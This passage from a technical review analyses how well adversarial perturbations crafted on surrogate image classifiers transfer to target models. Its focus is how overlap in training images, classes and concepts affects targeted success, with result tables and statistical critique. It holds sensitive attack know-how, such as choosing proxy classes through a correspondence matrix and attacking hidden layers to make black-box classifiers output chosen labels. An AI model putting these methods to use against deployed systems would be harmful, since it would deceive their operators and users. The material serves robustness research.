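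When both models were trained on all of ImageNet, the output-layer attack made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen class 3.0% of the time, while the attack on five hidden layers plus the output did so 57.9% of the time. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* explains this difference by proposing that a network's middle layers hold features suited to the data and the task, while its last layers process these features in ways specific to that network. The extra classifiers gave some support for this explanation by showing that the output-layer attack disturbed only the surrogate's last few layers and hardly affected the target's hidden layers.

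If that is right, an attack on the middle layers avoids much of what is specific to an architecture but still depends on what the surrogate learned from its training data. The attack should therefore be weaker against a target trained on different data.

### Targeted success fell more than the error rate

The table gives the error rate and then the targeted success. Every attack aims at a particular class, but the error rate also counts images that the model assigned to another wrong class.

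| Attack on the surrogate | Target B, surrogate B | Target B, surrogate A | Target A, surrogate A | Target A, surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 33.5% / 21.4% | 37.8% / 11.7% | 29.9% / 19.2% | 34.8% / 11.4% |
| One hidden layer | 70.9% / 60.8% | 67.7% / 45.8% | 66.0% / 57.3% | 67.0% / 40.8% |
| Five hidden layers | 79.7% / 75.4% | 76.5% / 61.9% | 79.4% / 75.9% | 73.5% / 54.0% |
| Five hidden layers and output | 81.8% / 78.5% | 77.0% / 63.1% | 80.9% / 77.8% | 74.4% / 56.2% |

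Using the other subset lowered targeted success for every attack and both targets. For the strongest attack, targeted success fell by 15 points against the target trained on B and by 22 points against the target trained on A, while the error rate fell by only 5 and 7 points. The shared-feature argument predicts this difference.

The output-layer attack lost a larger share of its targeted success when the surrogate was trained on the other subset. It kept 55% to 59%, whereas the strongest feature-space attack kept 72% to 80%. The choice of attack mattered far more than the change of subset. With no shared images, the strongest attack reached 63.1% on the target trained on B, about three times what the output-layer attack achieved with a surrogate trained on the target's own images. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim.

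The error rate of the output-layer attack rose when overlap fell, by 4 points against one target and 5 against the other. The choice of attacked images probably explains this. Inkawhich and colleagues took them from the surrogate's subset, so attacks from a surrogate trained on A against the target trained on B used pictures of jays and malamutes, which the target had never trained on. They excluded the 12% of these pictures that the target misclassified without an attack, but it probably classified many of the others correctly by only a small margin. Even a weak attack can make the target misclassify such pictures, though rarely as the intended class.

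Unfamiliar images would also help the feature-space attacks, so the drops in the table may understate how much the attacker loses by training on other data. Attacking B's images with both surrogates would have avoided this problem.

The experiment also changes several kinds of overlap at once. Replacing subset B with subset A removes every shared image, changes the breeds and species within each shared class, and swaps five classes for others. In the medical experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, removing the shared images alone caused a sizeable loss of transfer. The 15 to 22 points therefore can't be attributed to the labels.

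### When one model's classes contain the other's

Inkawhich and colleagues also used two models trained on all of ImageNet. They attacked the small models with a ResNet-50, and used the small models to attack a DenseNet-121. For the attacks on the DenseNet-121, they added subset C, which has 20 classes made from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 73 each for A and B.

| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Output layer | Five hidden layers | Five hidden layers and output |
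|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 33.5% / 21.4% | 79.7% / 75.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 16.4% / 3.3% | 59.2% / 45.5% | 48.8% / 36.3% |
| All of ImageNet | A | 12.6% / 2.7% | 58.4% / 45.5% | 47.8% / 37.5% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 29.2% / 0.9% | 58.8% / 12.2% | 59.3% / 12.6% |
| B | All of ImageNet | 32.0% / 1.0% | 60.7% / 11.7% | 61.3% / 12.2% |
| C | All of ImageNet | 35.3% / 2.7% | 80.5% / 22.4% | 81.1% / 23.9% |
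| All of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | 44.7% / 3.0% | 94.2% / 38.6% | 90.9% / 57.9% |

The ImageNet surrogate's training set contained every image used to train the target on B, but its best attack reached only 59.2% error and 45.5% targeted success. The surrogate trained on A, which shared no training images with the target, reached 77.0% and 63.1%.

That comparison is not quite fair to the ImageNet surrogate. The researchers searched again for the best hidden layers for the 15-class surrogates, but reused the layers from their main ImageNet tests for the ImageNet surrogate. This time they also took the attacked images from the target's own subset, so the ImageNet surrogate did not benefit from unfamiliar images.

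A fairer comparison is between the ImageNet surrogate and the one trained on B, both using the output-layer attack, which requires no choice of hidden layers. Both surrogates were used to attack the same target with images from B, although the ImageNet surrogate's attacks also covered B's five unshared classes. Targeted success was 3.3% for the ImageNet surrogate and 21.4% for the one trained on B. Adding more than 900 classes to the surrogate's training data thus made its attacks much worse, even though that data still included all of the target's images.

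The usual measures of overlap partly capture this. With the larger training set as the denominator, the sample overlap between B and ImageNet is only about 7%, but attacks transferred better between A and B, which share no samples. The share of the target's images available to the attacker would predict transfer even less well, since it would be 100% for the ImageNet surrogate.

Any symmetric measure of overlap also gives the same value when the surrogate and the target exchange training data, but transfer changed with direction. Attacks on five hidden layers had a targeted success rate of 45.5% from ImageNet to B and 11.7% from B to ImageNet. The output-layer attack produced an error rate of 16.4% from ImageNet to B and 32.0% from B to ImageNet, so which direction works better depends on how transfer is measured.

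Some of this asymmetry comes from the scoring. When the target was the ImageNet model and the attack aimed at "dog", Inkawhich and colleagues counted a success only if the model predicted one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and a boat image classified as any of the others counted as a failure. They scored errors the same way, so a malamute that the ImageNet model classified as a husky counted as an error. This rule lowers targeted success and raises the error rate for small surrogates, which is the pattern in the table. For five hidden layers, the error rates in the two directions were almost equal (59.2% and 60.7%).

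A real asymmetry can also arise without any difference in shared features, because gradient alignment is the same in both directions but the target's gradient size and margin are not. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) tested the effect of gradient size with ten pairs of LeNet networks per condition. The two networks in a pair started from the same random weights but were trained to have gradients of different sizes. Transfer rates in the two directions were much closer when the gradient sizes were similar, and a quadratic function of the second network's gradient size fitted the transfer rates closely (R² = 0.93).

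This cannot explain why the ImageNet surrogate did worse than the one trained on B, because they attacked the same target.

### Task complexity and granularity

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that small surrogates transfer poorly to the ImageNet model because their task is simpler, so they learn less detailed features. Research on label granularity, or how finely labels divide the images, offers some support for this explanation. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) uses the example of a network that has to tell cats from dogs. The network can succeed with the features that most cats share and ignore those that mark particular breeds. If each breed has its own label, the network has to learn the rarer features too.

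*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves a version of this for an idealised network. The network almost certainly fails to learn the fine-grained features in any realistic amount of time when it is trained on easy examples with coarse labels, but it learns them as well as the common features when the labels are fine.

These results fit the attacks on the ImageNet model. A surrogate trained with a single dog label for bassets, collies and malamutes is unlikely to learn what separates a malamute from a husky, so it is of little use to an attacker trying to make the ImageNet model predict a particular breed.

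They don't explain transfer in the opposite direction, from the ImageNet surrogate to a 15-class target. If fine labels teach a network the common features as well as the detailed ones, the surrogate should have every feature the target uses, and its attacks should transfer well.

The attack's objective may be the problem. To turn a picture into a "bird" for the target trained on B, Inkawhich and colleagues picked one of the five species in that class at random and aimed the surrogate at it. (The species is a proxy for the broader class, an idea that Inkawhich and colleagues later took further with models that have no class in common.) Suppose the species is the robin. The surrogate's probability for it can be written as a product,

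$$p(\text{robin} \mid x) = p(\text{bird} \mid x)\; p(\text{robin} \mid \text{bird}, x)$$

where p(bird | x) is the surrogate's total probability for the five species. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(\text{robin} \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(\text{bird} \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(\text{robin} \mid \text{bird}, x)$$

An output-layer attack follows the sum of the two terms. The second term moves the picture away from the other four species and towards the robin, which is useless against a model that has one label for all five. If the two terms are perpendicular and equally long, an attack with an L2 budget has only 71% of the effect on "bird" that following the first term alone would have. An attacker who knows the target's classes could drop the second term by adding up the five species' probabilities and attacking the total. Inkawhich and colleagues did not test this.

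One of their results is consistent with this account. Adding the surrogate's final prediction to the attack on five hidden layers raised targeted success slightly when both models had 15 classes, but lowered it from 45.5% to 36.3% when the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the target was trained on B. They attribute the drop to differences between the two models' decision boundaries, and the boundaries between species are an obvious one.

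The results for subset C are harder to interpret because it differs from A and B in both size and granularity. C has only five more classes than A or B, yet the strongest attack from it had about twice the targeted success against the ImageNet model and an error rate 20 points higher. The researchers conclude that the size of the subset matters greatly, but C's classes are also narrower. Its five dog breeds are all retrievers, and it separates house cats from big cats and beetles from butterflies. An attack towards "retriever" has a more definite direction than one towards a mixture of bassets and malamutes, and is more likely to end at one of the five breeds that count as a success.

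*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also gives a reason to doubt that five extra classes matter so much on their own. On CIFAR-100, training with fine labels improved coarse classification accuracy, but the gain became negligible beyond 15 coarse classes. However, the study measured accuracy rather than adversarial transfer, and a network can classify 15 broad groups well without the features needed to attack a model with 1,000 narrow classes.

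### Adding classes to the surrogate

Jalwana and colleagues varied the number of classes more directly. They trained surrogates with 2, 14 or 25 classes on images from their web collection, then used these surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations. They measured how much the perturbations lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models. Ten of the 25 classes are not in ImageNet. For comparison, they also used surrogates trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

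| Surrogate networks, used together | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | 1,000 classes, same data as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Transfer generally improved with more classes, which supports the granularity explanation. But Jalwana and colleagues used about 1,000 training images per class, so the surrogates with more classes also had more data. Adding a fourth network to the 14-class surrogates helped more than adding 11 classes did. For the last combination of networks, going from 14 to 25 classes made transfer slightly worse.

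A surrogate with 25 classes and no images in common with the target came within 4 to 14 points of a surrogate with complete overlap. The researchers used untargeted attacks and tested them on pictures from only six classes, so the result is compatible with the very low targeted success that Inkawhich and colleagues found for small surrogates.

In the opposite direction, Jalwana and colleagues attacked the small models with ImageNet surrogates. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 points for targets with two classes, 38 points for those with 14 classes and 50 points for those with 25. They conclude that models with fewer classes are more robust, but the averages cover different sets of surrogates. With the three-network surrogate, which they tested on all three kinds of target, the drops were 34, 44 and 27 points respectively. A model with two classes also has only one wrong answer, so a perturbation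 that pushes a picture away from its class in an arbitrary direction is less likely to cause a mistake.

A 15-class surrogate could also do better than a 1,000-class one for other reasons. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* found that adversarial examples from simpler (more strongly regularised) surrogates transferred better on average, and Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness and gradient alignment together predicted most of a surrogate's success. A network with 15 easy classes may have a smoother loss than one with 1,000 similar classes, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not measure this.

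### Varying classes and images separately

Richards and colleagues set out to vary class overlap and image overlap independently. They changed the number of shared classes in steps and, for models that each trained on half of a dataset, they also changed the proportion of shared images.

The attacks used projected gradient descent on test images from the shared classes only, since a model cannot correctly classify an image whose class it lacks. The measure of success was the drop in the target model's accuracy.

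| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Shared classes predicted transfer better than shared images did on the two datasets with ten classes, but the reverse was true on the two with 100. Each kind of overlap correlated negatively with transfer in at least one case, so neither reliably raises it. Richards and colleagues conclude that an attacker or defender cannot predict an attack's success from overlap in the way one would expect.

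The number of classes may explain the split. Removing one of ten classes eliminates a ninth of the possible wrong answers, and often the most likely one, whereas with 100 classes a suitable alternative usually remains. The networks trained on 100 classes also had more opportunity to memorise individual images. But the four datasets differ in too many respects to show which difference is responsible.

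A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. It can be close to 1 when success rises steadily from 50% to 52% as overlap grows, and only 0.6 when success rises from 20% to 80% with a lot of scatter. But the correlations can be used to estimate how much of the variation in success is left unexplained by overlap. If the experiment combined every level of class overlap equally often with every level of image overlap, the two are uncorrelated, and the squares of their correlations with success add up to the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains. This share is 62% for CIFAR-10 and between 72% and 78% for the others. The rest would come from chance, curved relationships and interactions between the two kinds of overlap.

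Success varied most from run to run when the models shared few classes, partly because it was averaged over fewer classes. If success on individual classes has a standard deviation of 20 points, the result for a single shared class chosen at random has the same standard deviation. With four shared classes it falls to about 10 points, and with 16 to about 5. A cat, which a model easily confuses with a dog, may be much easier to attack than a ship, so high success in a run where cats are the only shared class could be mistaken for an effect of low overlap.

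### Masking classes during the attack

The classes that the models don't share can add to this variation. An untargeted attack raises the surrogate's loss on the correct class y. If z_k is the surrogate's score for class k and p_k its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

The attack pushes hardest towards the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, and as that probability grows, the other classes influence the attack less. For a particular image of a cat, that class might be "dog". The attack then works well if the target also has a dog class, but much of the perturbation may be wasted if it doesn't.

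Richards and colleagues modified projected gradient descent to mask a random selection of the surrogate's classes during the attack, so that the perturbation cannot rely on them. This simulates a target that lacks some of the surrogate's classes. The masked attack's success varied smoothly with class overlap, and the researchers propose that attackers use it to estimate a lower bound on their success against a target whose classes they don't know.

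The models' features were the same under both attacks, so some of the irregularity in the original results must have come from how projected gradient descent chooses a direction, rather than from how many features the models shared. The smooth trend is evidence only about the masked attack, and an attacker who uses the ordinary attack would still get irregular results.

Suya and colleagues cite the study by Richards and colleagues as showing that removing a high overlap in training data can significantly undermine an attack, and they describe masking as a way to limit this effect. The study's results were more complicated. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the models shared fewer images on CIFAR-10 and fewer classes on CIFAR-100.

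Defences also affect transfer, and neither kind of overlap accounts for them. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), surrogates with adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels) produced attacks that transferred better than those from ordinary surrogates. Targets that were also adversarially trained averaged only 13% accuracy under these attacks. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that more robustness is not always better for the attacker. If only one of two model pairs has a defence, the defence can easily affect transfer more than the difference in overlap does.

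### Why the two studies disagree

Inkawhich and colleagues found that targeted attacks consistently succeeded less often when overlap was lower, while Richards and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The perturbation budget may well explain the difference, since a large budget can hide the effect of losing shared features, as it did in the toy calculation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Richards and colleagues used a budget nearly five times as large as Inkawhich and colleagues did.

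However, Richards and colleagues do not state the scale of their 0.3 budget. Many programs standardise images before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If Richards and colleagues applied their budget after this step, 0.3 would correspond to about 19/255, and the two studies would have used almost the same budget. The high correlations with shared images on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet also suggest that the attacks there were weak enough for overlap to make a difference.

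Richards and colleagues ran few repetitions, and only one for a check on ImageNet. With 25 independent results, a correlation of −0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.63 to 0.10, so the negative correlation with shared classes on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.81 would have an interval of about 0.61 to 0.91, so the strong correlations are more credible than the weak or negative ones. Inkawhich and colleagues averaged over many images and target classes, but trained only one network for each architecture and subset, so they also could not measure how much a newly trained surrogate would change the result.

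Restricting the attack to shared classes creates a further problem when the number of shared classes varies, because the attacked images then change with the level of overlap. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments on MNIST, success depended heavily on the starting image. Inkawhich and colleagues kept the same ten shared classes throughout their comparison of A and B, although they changed the images within them.

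The drop in accuracy is also an awkward measure. A target that falls from 90% to 50% loses 40 points, or 44% of its correct answers, while one that falls from 60% to 30% loses 30 points, or half of its correct answers. The first attack looks better by accuracy drop, but the second looks better by error rate. If some combinations of classes are harder to tell apart than others, the target's initial accuracy will vary with its classes, and the correlations will partly reflect that variation.

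More importantly, an accuracy drop counts every mistake equally, whereas the consistent losses that Inkawhich and colleagues found were in targeted success. Their error rates, which are closer to what Richards and colleagues measured, were inconsistent too. With the output-layer attack, the error rate rose against both targets when the surrogate and the target shared no images.

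## Disjoint label sets with related concepts

When two models have no classes in common, an attacker cannot run a targeted attack in the usual way, because the surrogate has no output for the class the attacker wants the target model to predict. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich and colleagues aimed at a related class instead. To make a model predict "snake", for example, they used a surrogate with no snake class and perturbed images towards its lizard class. The two models share no labels or training samples in the main experiments, so the experiments differ in how closely the models' classes are related.

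### Choosing a proxy class

The attacker first submits unaltered pictures of the surrogate's classes to the target model and counts the labels that come back. These counts form a class correspondence matrix M. Its entry for surrogate class i and target-model class j is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{images of class } i \text{ that the target model labels } j}{\text{all images of class } i \text{ submitted}}$$

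If the target model labels 70 of 100 lizard pictures "snake", the entry for lizard and snake is 0.7. An attacker who wants the label "snake" chooses a surrogate class with a high entry for snake as the proxy class. The attacker then runs an ordinary targeted attack on the surrogate to make it predict the proxy class.

The attacker needs only the target model's top label and builds the matrix once, before altering any image. Building it can still take many queries. In their largest experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues used the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. But most of the strong correspondences were ones a person would expect. Target models labelled many insects and beetles as spiders, and many trains and boats as large vehicles. An attacker might therefore guess the proxies without any queries.

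The pattern was nearly the same for a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-169 and a VGG-19 with the same training data. A model without a lizard class still has to give every lizard picture one of its own labels. Any accurate model with a snake class has probably learned to associate scaly skin with snakes, since scales separate snakes from dogs and vehicles. The architecture affects how a network detects scales but not which class they indicate. An attacker who has the matrix for one model can therefore reuse it if the owner switches to another architecture.

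### Thirty groups of classes, divided in two ways

Inkawhich and colleagues merged 150 ImageNet classes into 30 groups of five, then divided the groups between the surrogate and the target model in two ways.

| | Surrogate's classes | Target model's classes |
|---|---|---|
| First split | fish, bird, lizard, spider, hound, spaniel, house cat, insect, boat, small vehicle, mustelid, turtle, drinkware, fruit, instrument | crab, butterfly, snake, beetle, terrier, retriever, big cat, fungus, train, large vehicle, big game, monkey, clothing, sports ball, computer |
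| Second split | hound, terrier, spaniel, retriever, insect, beetle, butterfly, train, instrument, boat, turtle, crab, drinkware, fruit, monkey | house cat, big cat, lizard, snake, fish, bird, spider, small vehicle, large vehicle, computer, big game, mustelid, sports ball, clothing, fungus |

(Mustelids are weasels, otters and their relatives.) In the first split, both models have classes for dogs, cats and road vehicles, though of different kinds. In the second, only the surrogate has dog classes, and only the target model has classes for cats and road vehicles. Inkawhich and colleagues designed the second split to have less conceptual overlap, but judged the overlap by eye.

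For each split, they trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 as surrogates and six other networks as target models. They compared the momentum output-layer attack with the feature distribution attack, which here used four hidden layers of each surrogate. Both attacks used the two surrogates at once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each pair had about 3,300 starting images, all from the target model's classes and all classified correctly by that model.

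The table gives the error rate and then the targeted success for the attack on "snake" through "lizard" in the first split.

| Target model | Output-layer attack | Feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 30.5% / 11.5% | 63.7% / 52.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.0% / 10.7% | 64.9% / 56.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.8% / 12.7% | 79.0% / 70.6% |
| VGG-19 | 32.7% / 9.9% | 77.3% / 47.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 36.7% / 14.9% | 68.8% / 55.8% |
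| ResNeXt-50 | 32.7% / 14.1% | 65.1% / 56.5% |
| Average | 31.6% / 12.3% | 69.8% / 56.5% |

Under the feature-space attack, the target models predicted "snake", the intended wrong class, 56.5% of the time, which accounted for about four in five of their errors. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, the models would have predicted "snake" 5% of the time. The surrogates had never trained on snakes, but what they had learned about lizards was enough to cause these errors.

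### Results for the two splits

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the eleven pairs with the strongest correspondence in the first split and the ten strongest in the second. These are the results of the feature-space attack, averaged over the six target models:

| Split | Chosen class | Proxy class | Error rate | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
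| First | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| First | Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| First | Big cat | House cat | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| First | Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| First | Crab | Turtle | 62.3% | 25.1% |
| First | Crab | Fish | 61.3% | 25.0% |
| First | Monkey | Mustelid | 63.4% | 13.7% |
| First | Clothing | Instrument | 42.5% | 8.9% |
| First | Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
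| First | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Second | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Second | Spider | Insect | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Second | Spider | Beetle | 50.7% | 27.8% |
| Second | Mustelid | Monkey | 58.9% | 24.3% |
| Second | House cat | Spaniel | 59.7% | 22.5% |
| Second | Big game | Retriever | 59.8% | 18.4% |
| Second | Fungus | Crab | 55.7% | 8.8% |
| Second | Clothing | Instrument | 43.8% | 8.2% |
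| Second | Large vehicle | Boat | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| Second | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |

Averaging over the pairs gives:

| Attack | First split, error / targeted | Second split, error / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | 63.5% / 32.5% | 54.5% / 21.1% |
| Output layer | 27.1% / 7.3% | 27.1% / 5.2% |

With the feature-space attack, the error rate for the second split was 86% of the rate for the first, but targeted success was only 65% as high. The shared-feature argument predicts this pattern, which also appeared when the same group tested models with ten shared classes. Targeted success was higher in those later tests (54% to 62% for attacks on five hidden layers), as expected with more overlap, but the comparison is rough because they used two surrogates at once, different target models and different starting images.

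Inkawhich and colleagues infer that less conceptual overlap probably means "a smaller intersection between the feature sets" that their attacks can exploit. The output-layer attack provides little evidence for or against this. Its error rate was the same in both splits and its targeted success was low in both, but overlap makes little difference when an attack is weak, as in the toy calculation.

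### Other explanations for the difference

The inference is based on only two splits, and the difference between them is uncertain. Treating the pairs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 30 points for the 11-point gap in targeted success, and about 1 to 17 points for the 9-point gap in the error rate. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because all the pairs in a split share the same surrogates and target models.

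The gap in targeted success comes from a few pairs. The four best pairs in the first split average 61%, while the other seven average 16%, less than the second split's average. The medians of the two splits are only about five points apart (25% and 20%). The best pair in the first split also had an advantage because either of two dog classes counted as a success. Without it, the average falls from 32.5% to 28.8%.

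Some classes may be easier to target than others. The two lists of pairs aim at mostly different classes, so a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of overlap. For the two pairs that occur in both lists, targeted success did not fall much. It rose from 2.1% to 6.3% for large vehicle through boat and fell from 8.9% to 8.2% for clothing through instrument. Both rates started so low that they had little room to fall.

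The surrogates in the second split were also slightly less accurate (92% and 95%, compared with 94% and 96%), which could have weakened their attacks. The target models were less accurate too, by 1.7 points on average, which should have made them easier to fool. Seven of the 15 classes these surrogates were trained on are dogs or insects, so the surrogates may have learned a narrower range of features regardless of the target models' classes.

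Inkawhich and colleagues chose only the pairs with the strongest correspondence in each split. This could make the splits look more alike, because it leaves out the classes that have no good proxy. But they did not match the pairs for strength across splits, so the second list may contain weaker correspondences, which could make the splits look less alike.

Comparisons within a split avoid several of these problems. In the first split, the attack on "large vehicle" succeeded 65.3% of the time with small vehicles as the proxy and 2.1% with boats, and the attack on "beetle" succeeded 32.0% of the time with insects and 5.7% with spiders. Within each comparison, the surrogates, target models and chosen class were the same, so only the proxy can explain the difference. The better proxy was also the more closely related class, since beetles are insects, not spiders. This is better evidence for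 an effect of concept overlap than the difference between the splits. The pattern is less clear for other classes. Fish and turtles worked equally well as proxies for crabs, and crabs worked slightly better than fruit as a proxy for fungi.

None of these comparisons shows that the related classes share more features, because Inkawhich and colleagues did not measure features. Springer and colleagues devised a test that could help. They altered a picture until one network represented it much like another picture, then measured the cosine similarity between the two pictures' representations in a different network. Running this test on both splits would show whether less of the representation is shared between networks in the second split.

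### Why high correspondence was not enough

According to the matrix, boats were among the strongest proxies for large vehicles, but the attack through them almost never worked. The target models in the first split misclassified 59.9% of the attacked pictures. If those errors had been spread evenly over the wrong classes, the models would have labeled 4.3% of the pictures "large vehicle", twice as many as they did under the attack.

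An entry in the matrix can be high by process of elimination. A target model in the first split has to label a picture of a boat as one of its 15 classes, most of which are animals. It may output "large vehicle" on weak evidence because no other class fits better.

The matrix also measures something different from what an attack needs. It records which label the target model gives to complete pictures of the proxy class. The attack starts from pictures of other things and makes a small change to them. Let q be the proxy class, t the chosen class, and p_S and p_T the probabilities that the surrogate and the target model assign. By the same first-order argument as for gradient alignment, an output-layer attack with a small L2 budget ε changes the target model's log-probability of t by about

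$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log p_T(t \mid x)\|\,\cos\big(\nabla_x \log p_S(q \mid x),\ \nabla_x \log p_T(t \mid x)\big)$$

The matrix depends on the value of p_T(t | x) at pictures of boats, but the attack depends on the slope of log p_T(t | x) at pictures of dogs and crabs. A target model can therefore label nearly every boat a large vehicle even if the cosine is close to zero.

The surrogate's other classes also affect its gradient. In the first split, the surrogate also has small vehicles, so it has to learn what distinguishes a boat from a car. Making a picture more boat-like may then mean adding water and removing wheels, which would make it look less like a truck or a bus. The same pair did slightly better in the second split, where the surrogate has no road vehicles, but one small difference is weak evidence for this explanation.

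Inkawhich and colleagues clearly show that high correspondence is not sufficient for a reliable targeted attack. They also suggest that it is necessary, since they see no reason to expect success for a pair as unrelated as big game and bird, but they did not test this. Each matrix has 225 entries, and attacking a sample of the pairs with low correspondence would show whether targeted success rises with correspondence.

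Even a transfer attack that usually fails can move a picture in a useful direction. Inkawhich and colleagues followed some attacks with a second stage that estimated the target model's gradient by querying it with altered pictures. When they used the surrogate's "monkey" class to target "mustelid" in the other model, the feature-space attack alone succeeded 24% of the time. Adding 500 queries raised the success rate to 61%, and 1,000 raised it to 81%. Without the transfer attack, the same numbers of queries gave 12% and 30%. The monkey gradient in the surrogate was therefore partly aligned with the mustelid gradient in the target model.

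### The class of the starting picture

The averages combine very different success rates for different starting classes, and no starting class was best for every pair. Attacks on "snake" through "lizard" succeeded 84% of the time when they started from pictures of monkeys and 32% when they started from pictures of clothing. For "beetle" through "insect", success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi.

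This is another problem for the comparison of the two splits, because the starting pictures came from the target models' classes, and seven of the 15 classes changed. The ranges of 52 and 35 points are far larger than the 11-point gap between the splits. Averaging over 14 starting classes removes much of this variation, but perhaps not all of it.

An image may be easier to attack if it already resembles the class the attacker wants the model to predict. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) conjectured this from the number of queries its attack needed for different pairs of classes, and added that distances in a tree such as WordNet are too crude to measure the resemblance. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that target models often put adversarial examples in classes close in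 meaning to the original one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on 12 models that process images and text. On all 12, the starting and target images were more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones. The differences were small, and because the attacks were grouped by outcome afterwards, they don't show that similarity caused the success.

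A study of concept overlap therefore has to consider how the chosen class relates to both the proxy and the starting image. Only its relationship to the proxy concerns what the two models have in common.

### From objects to scenes

Inkawhich and colleagues also used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. About ten classes occur in both datasets. They selected 20 pairs of classes with high correspondence, and classed eight as shared and twelve as related, such as ImageNet's "mountain tent" and Places365's "campsite". They used three surrogates together and averaged the results over three target models.

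| Pairs | Output layer, error / targeted | Feature space, error / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Eight shared classes | 58.2% / 3.1% | 88.8% / 43.7% |
| Twelve related classes | 57.6% / 2.3% | 83.7% / 26.4% |

The error rate was about the same whether or not the classes were shared, but targeted success under the feature-space attack was 17 points higher for shared classes. This comparison is less confounded than the one between the two splits because every pair used the same surrogates and target models.

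The difference is again uncertain, since success rates varied widely in both groups. They ranged from 20.9% (barns) to 80.8% (shoe shops) among shared classes, and from 6.6% ("hot spring", paired with "geyser") to 59.5% ("campsite", paired with "mountain tent") among related classes. Four of the related pairs had higher success rates than the median for shared classes.

The division into shared and related classes is also debatable. Inkawhich and colleagues counted the pair "lighthouse" and "beacon" as related, but ImageNet's beacon class consists of lighthouses. The attack on this pair succeeded only 12.7% of the time, and moving it to the shared group would reduce the gap from 17 points to about 13. Two classes with the same content can therefore transfer worse than two that are only related, such as bedchamber and four-poster bed, which reached 55.3%. A bed takes up much of a typical bedroom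 picture, so its features may almost be enough to identify the scene.

Even 6.6% is far above chance when there are 364 possible wrong labels. The high error rates are less impressive, because many of the model's 365 scene classes are similar and a moderate disturbance can be enough to make it confuse two of them.

### Later attacks on unfamiliar classes

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues call transfer across domains the most challenging kind, because both the task and the meaning of the classes change. Much of the later work on it uses generators, which are networks that learn to produce perturbations. In *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues trained a generator that can target classes it was not trained on. The attacker gives it a picture of the desired class, and the generator mixes features of that picture into the starting image.

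Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, object that such tests leak information about the target model's data. Sun and colleagues' generator had not trained on the new classes, but the surrogate classifier it relied on had. Gonçalves and colleagues found similar leaks in several attacks that earlier papers had described as cross-domain, where the models' training data overlapped much more than that description suggested.

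Gonçalves and colleagues trained their own generator to match the features of a chosen picture in a middle layer of the surrogate. If f_ℓ is the output of that layer, x′ the altered picture and x_t the picture of the desired class, the main part of the loss is

$$1 - \cos\big(f_\ell(x'),\, f_\ell(x_t)\big)$$

This method needs no class labels, so attackers can target any class they have a picture of. The generator and the surrogate were both trained only on ImageNet, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. The table shows the results with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The first three rows each cover three target models, and the other rows each cover one.

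| Target model's classes | Random labels would score | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 0.5% | 8.4% to 10.7% |
| 100 aircraft types | 1% | 10.5% to 21.1% |
| 196 car models | 0.5% | 8.9% to 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10% | 19.3% |

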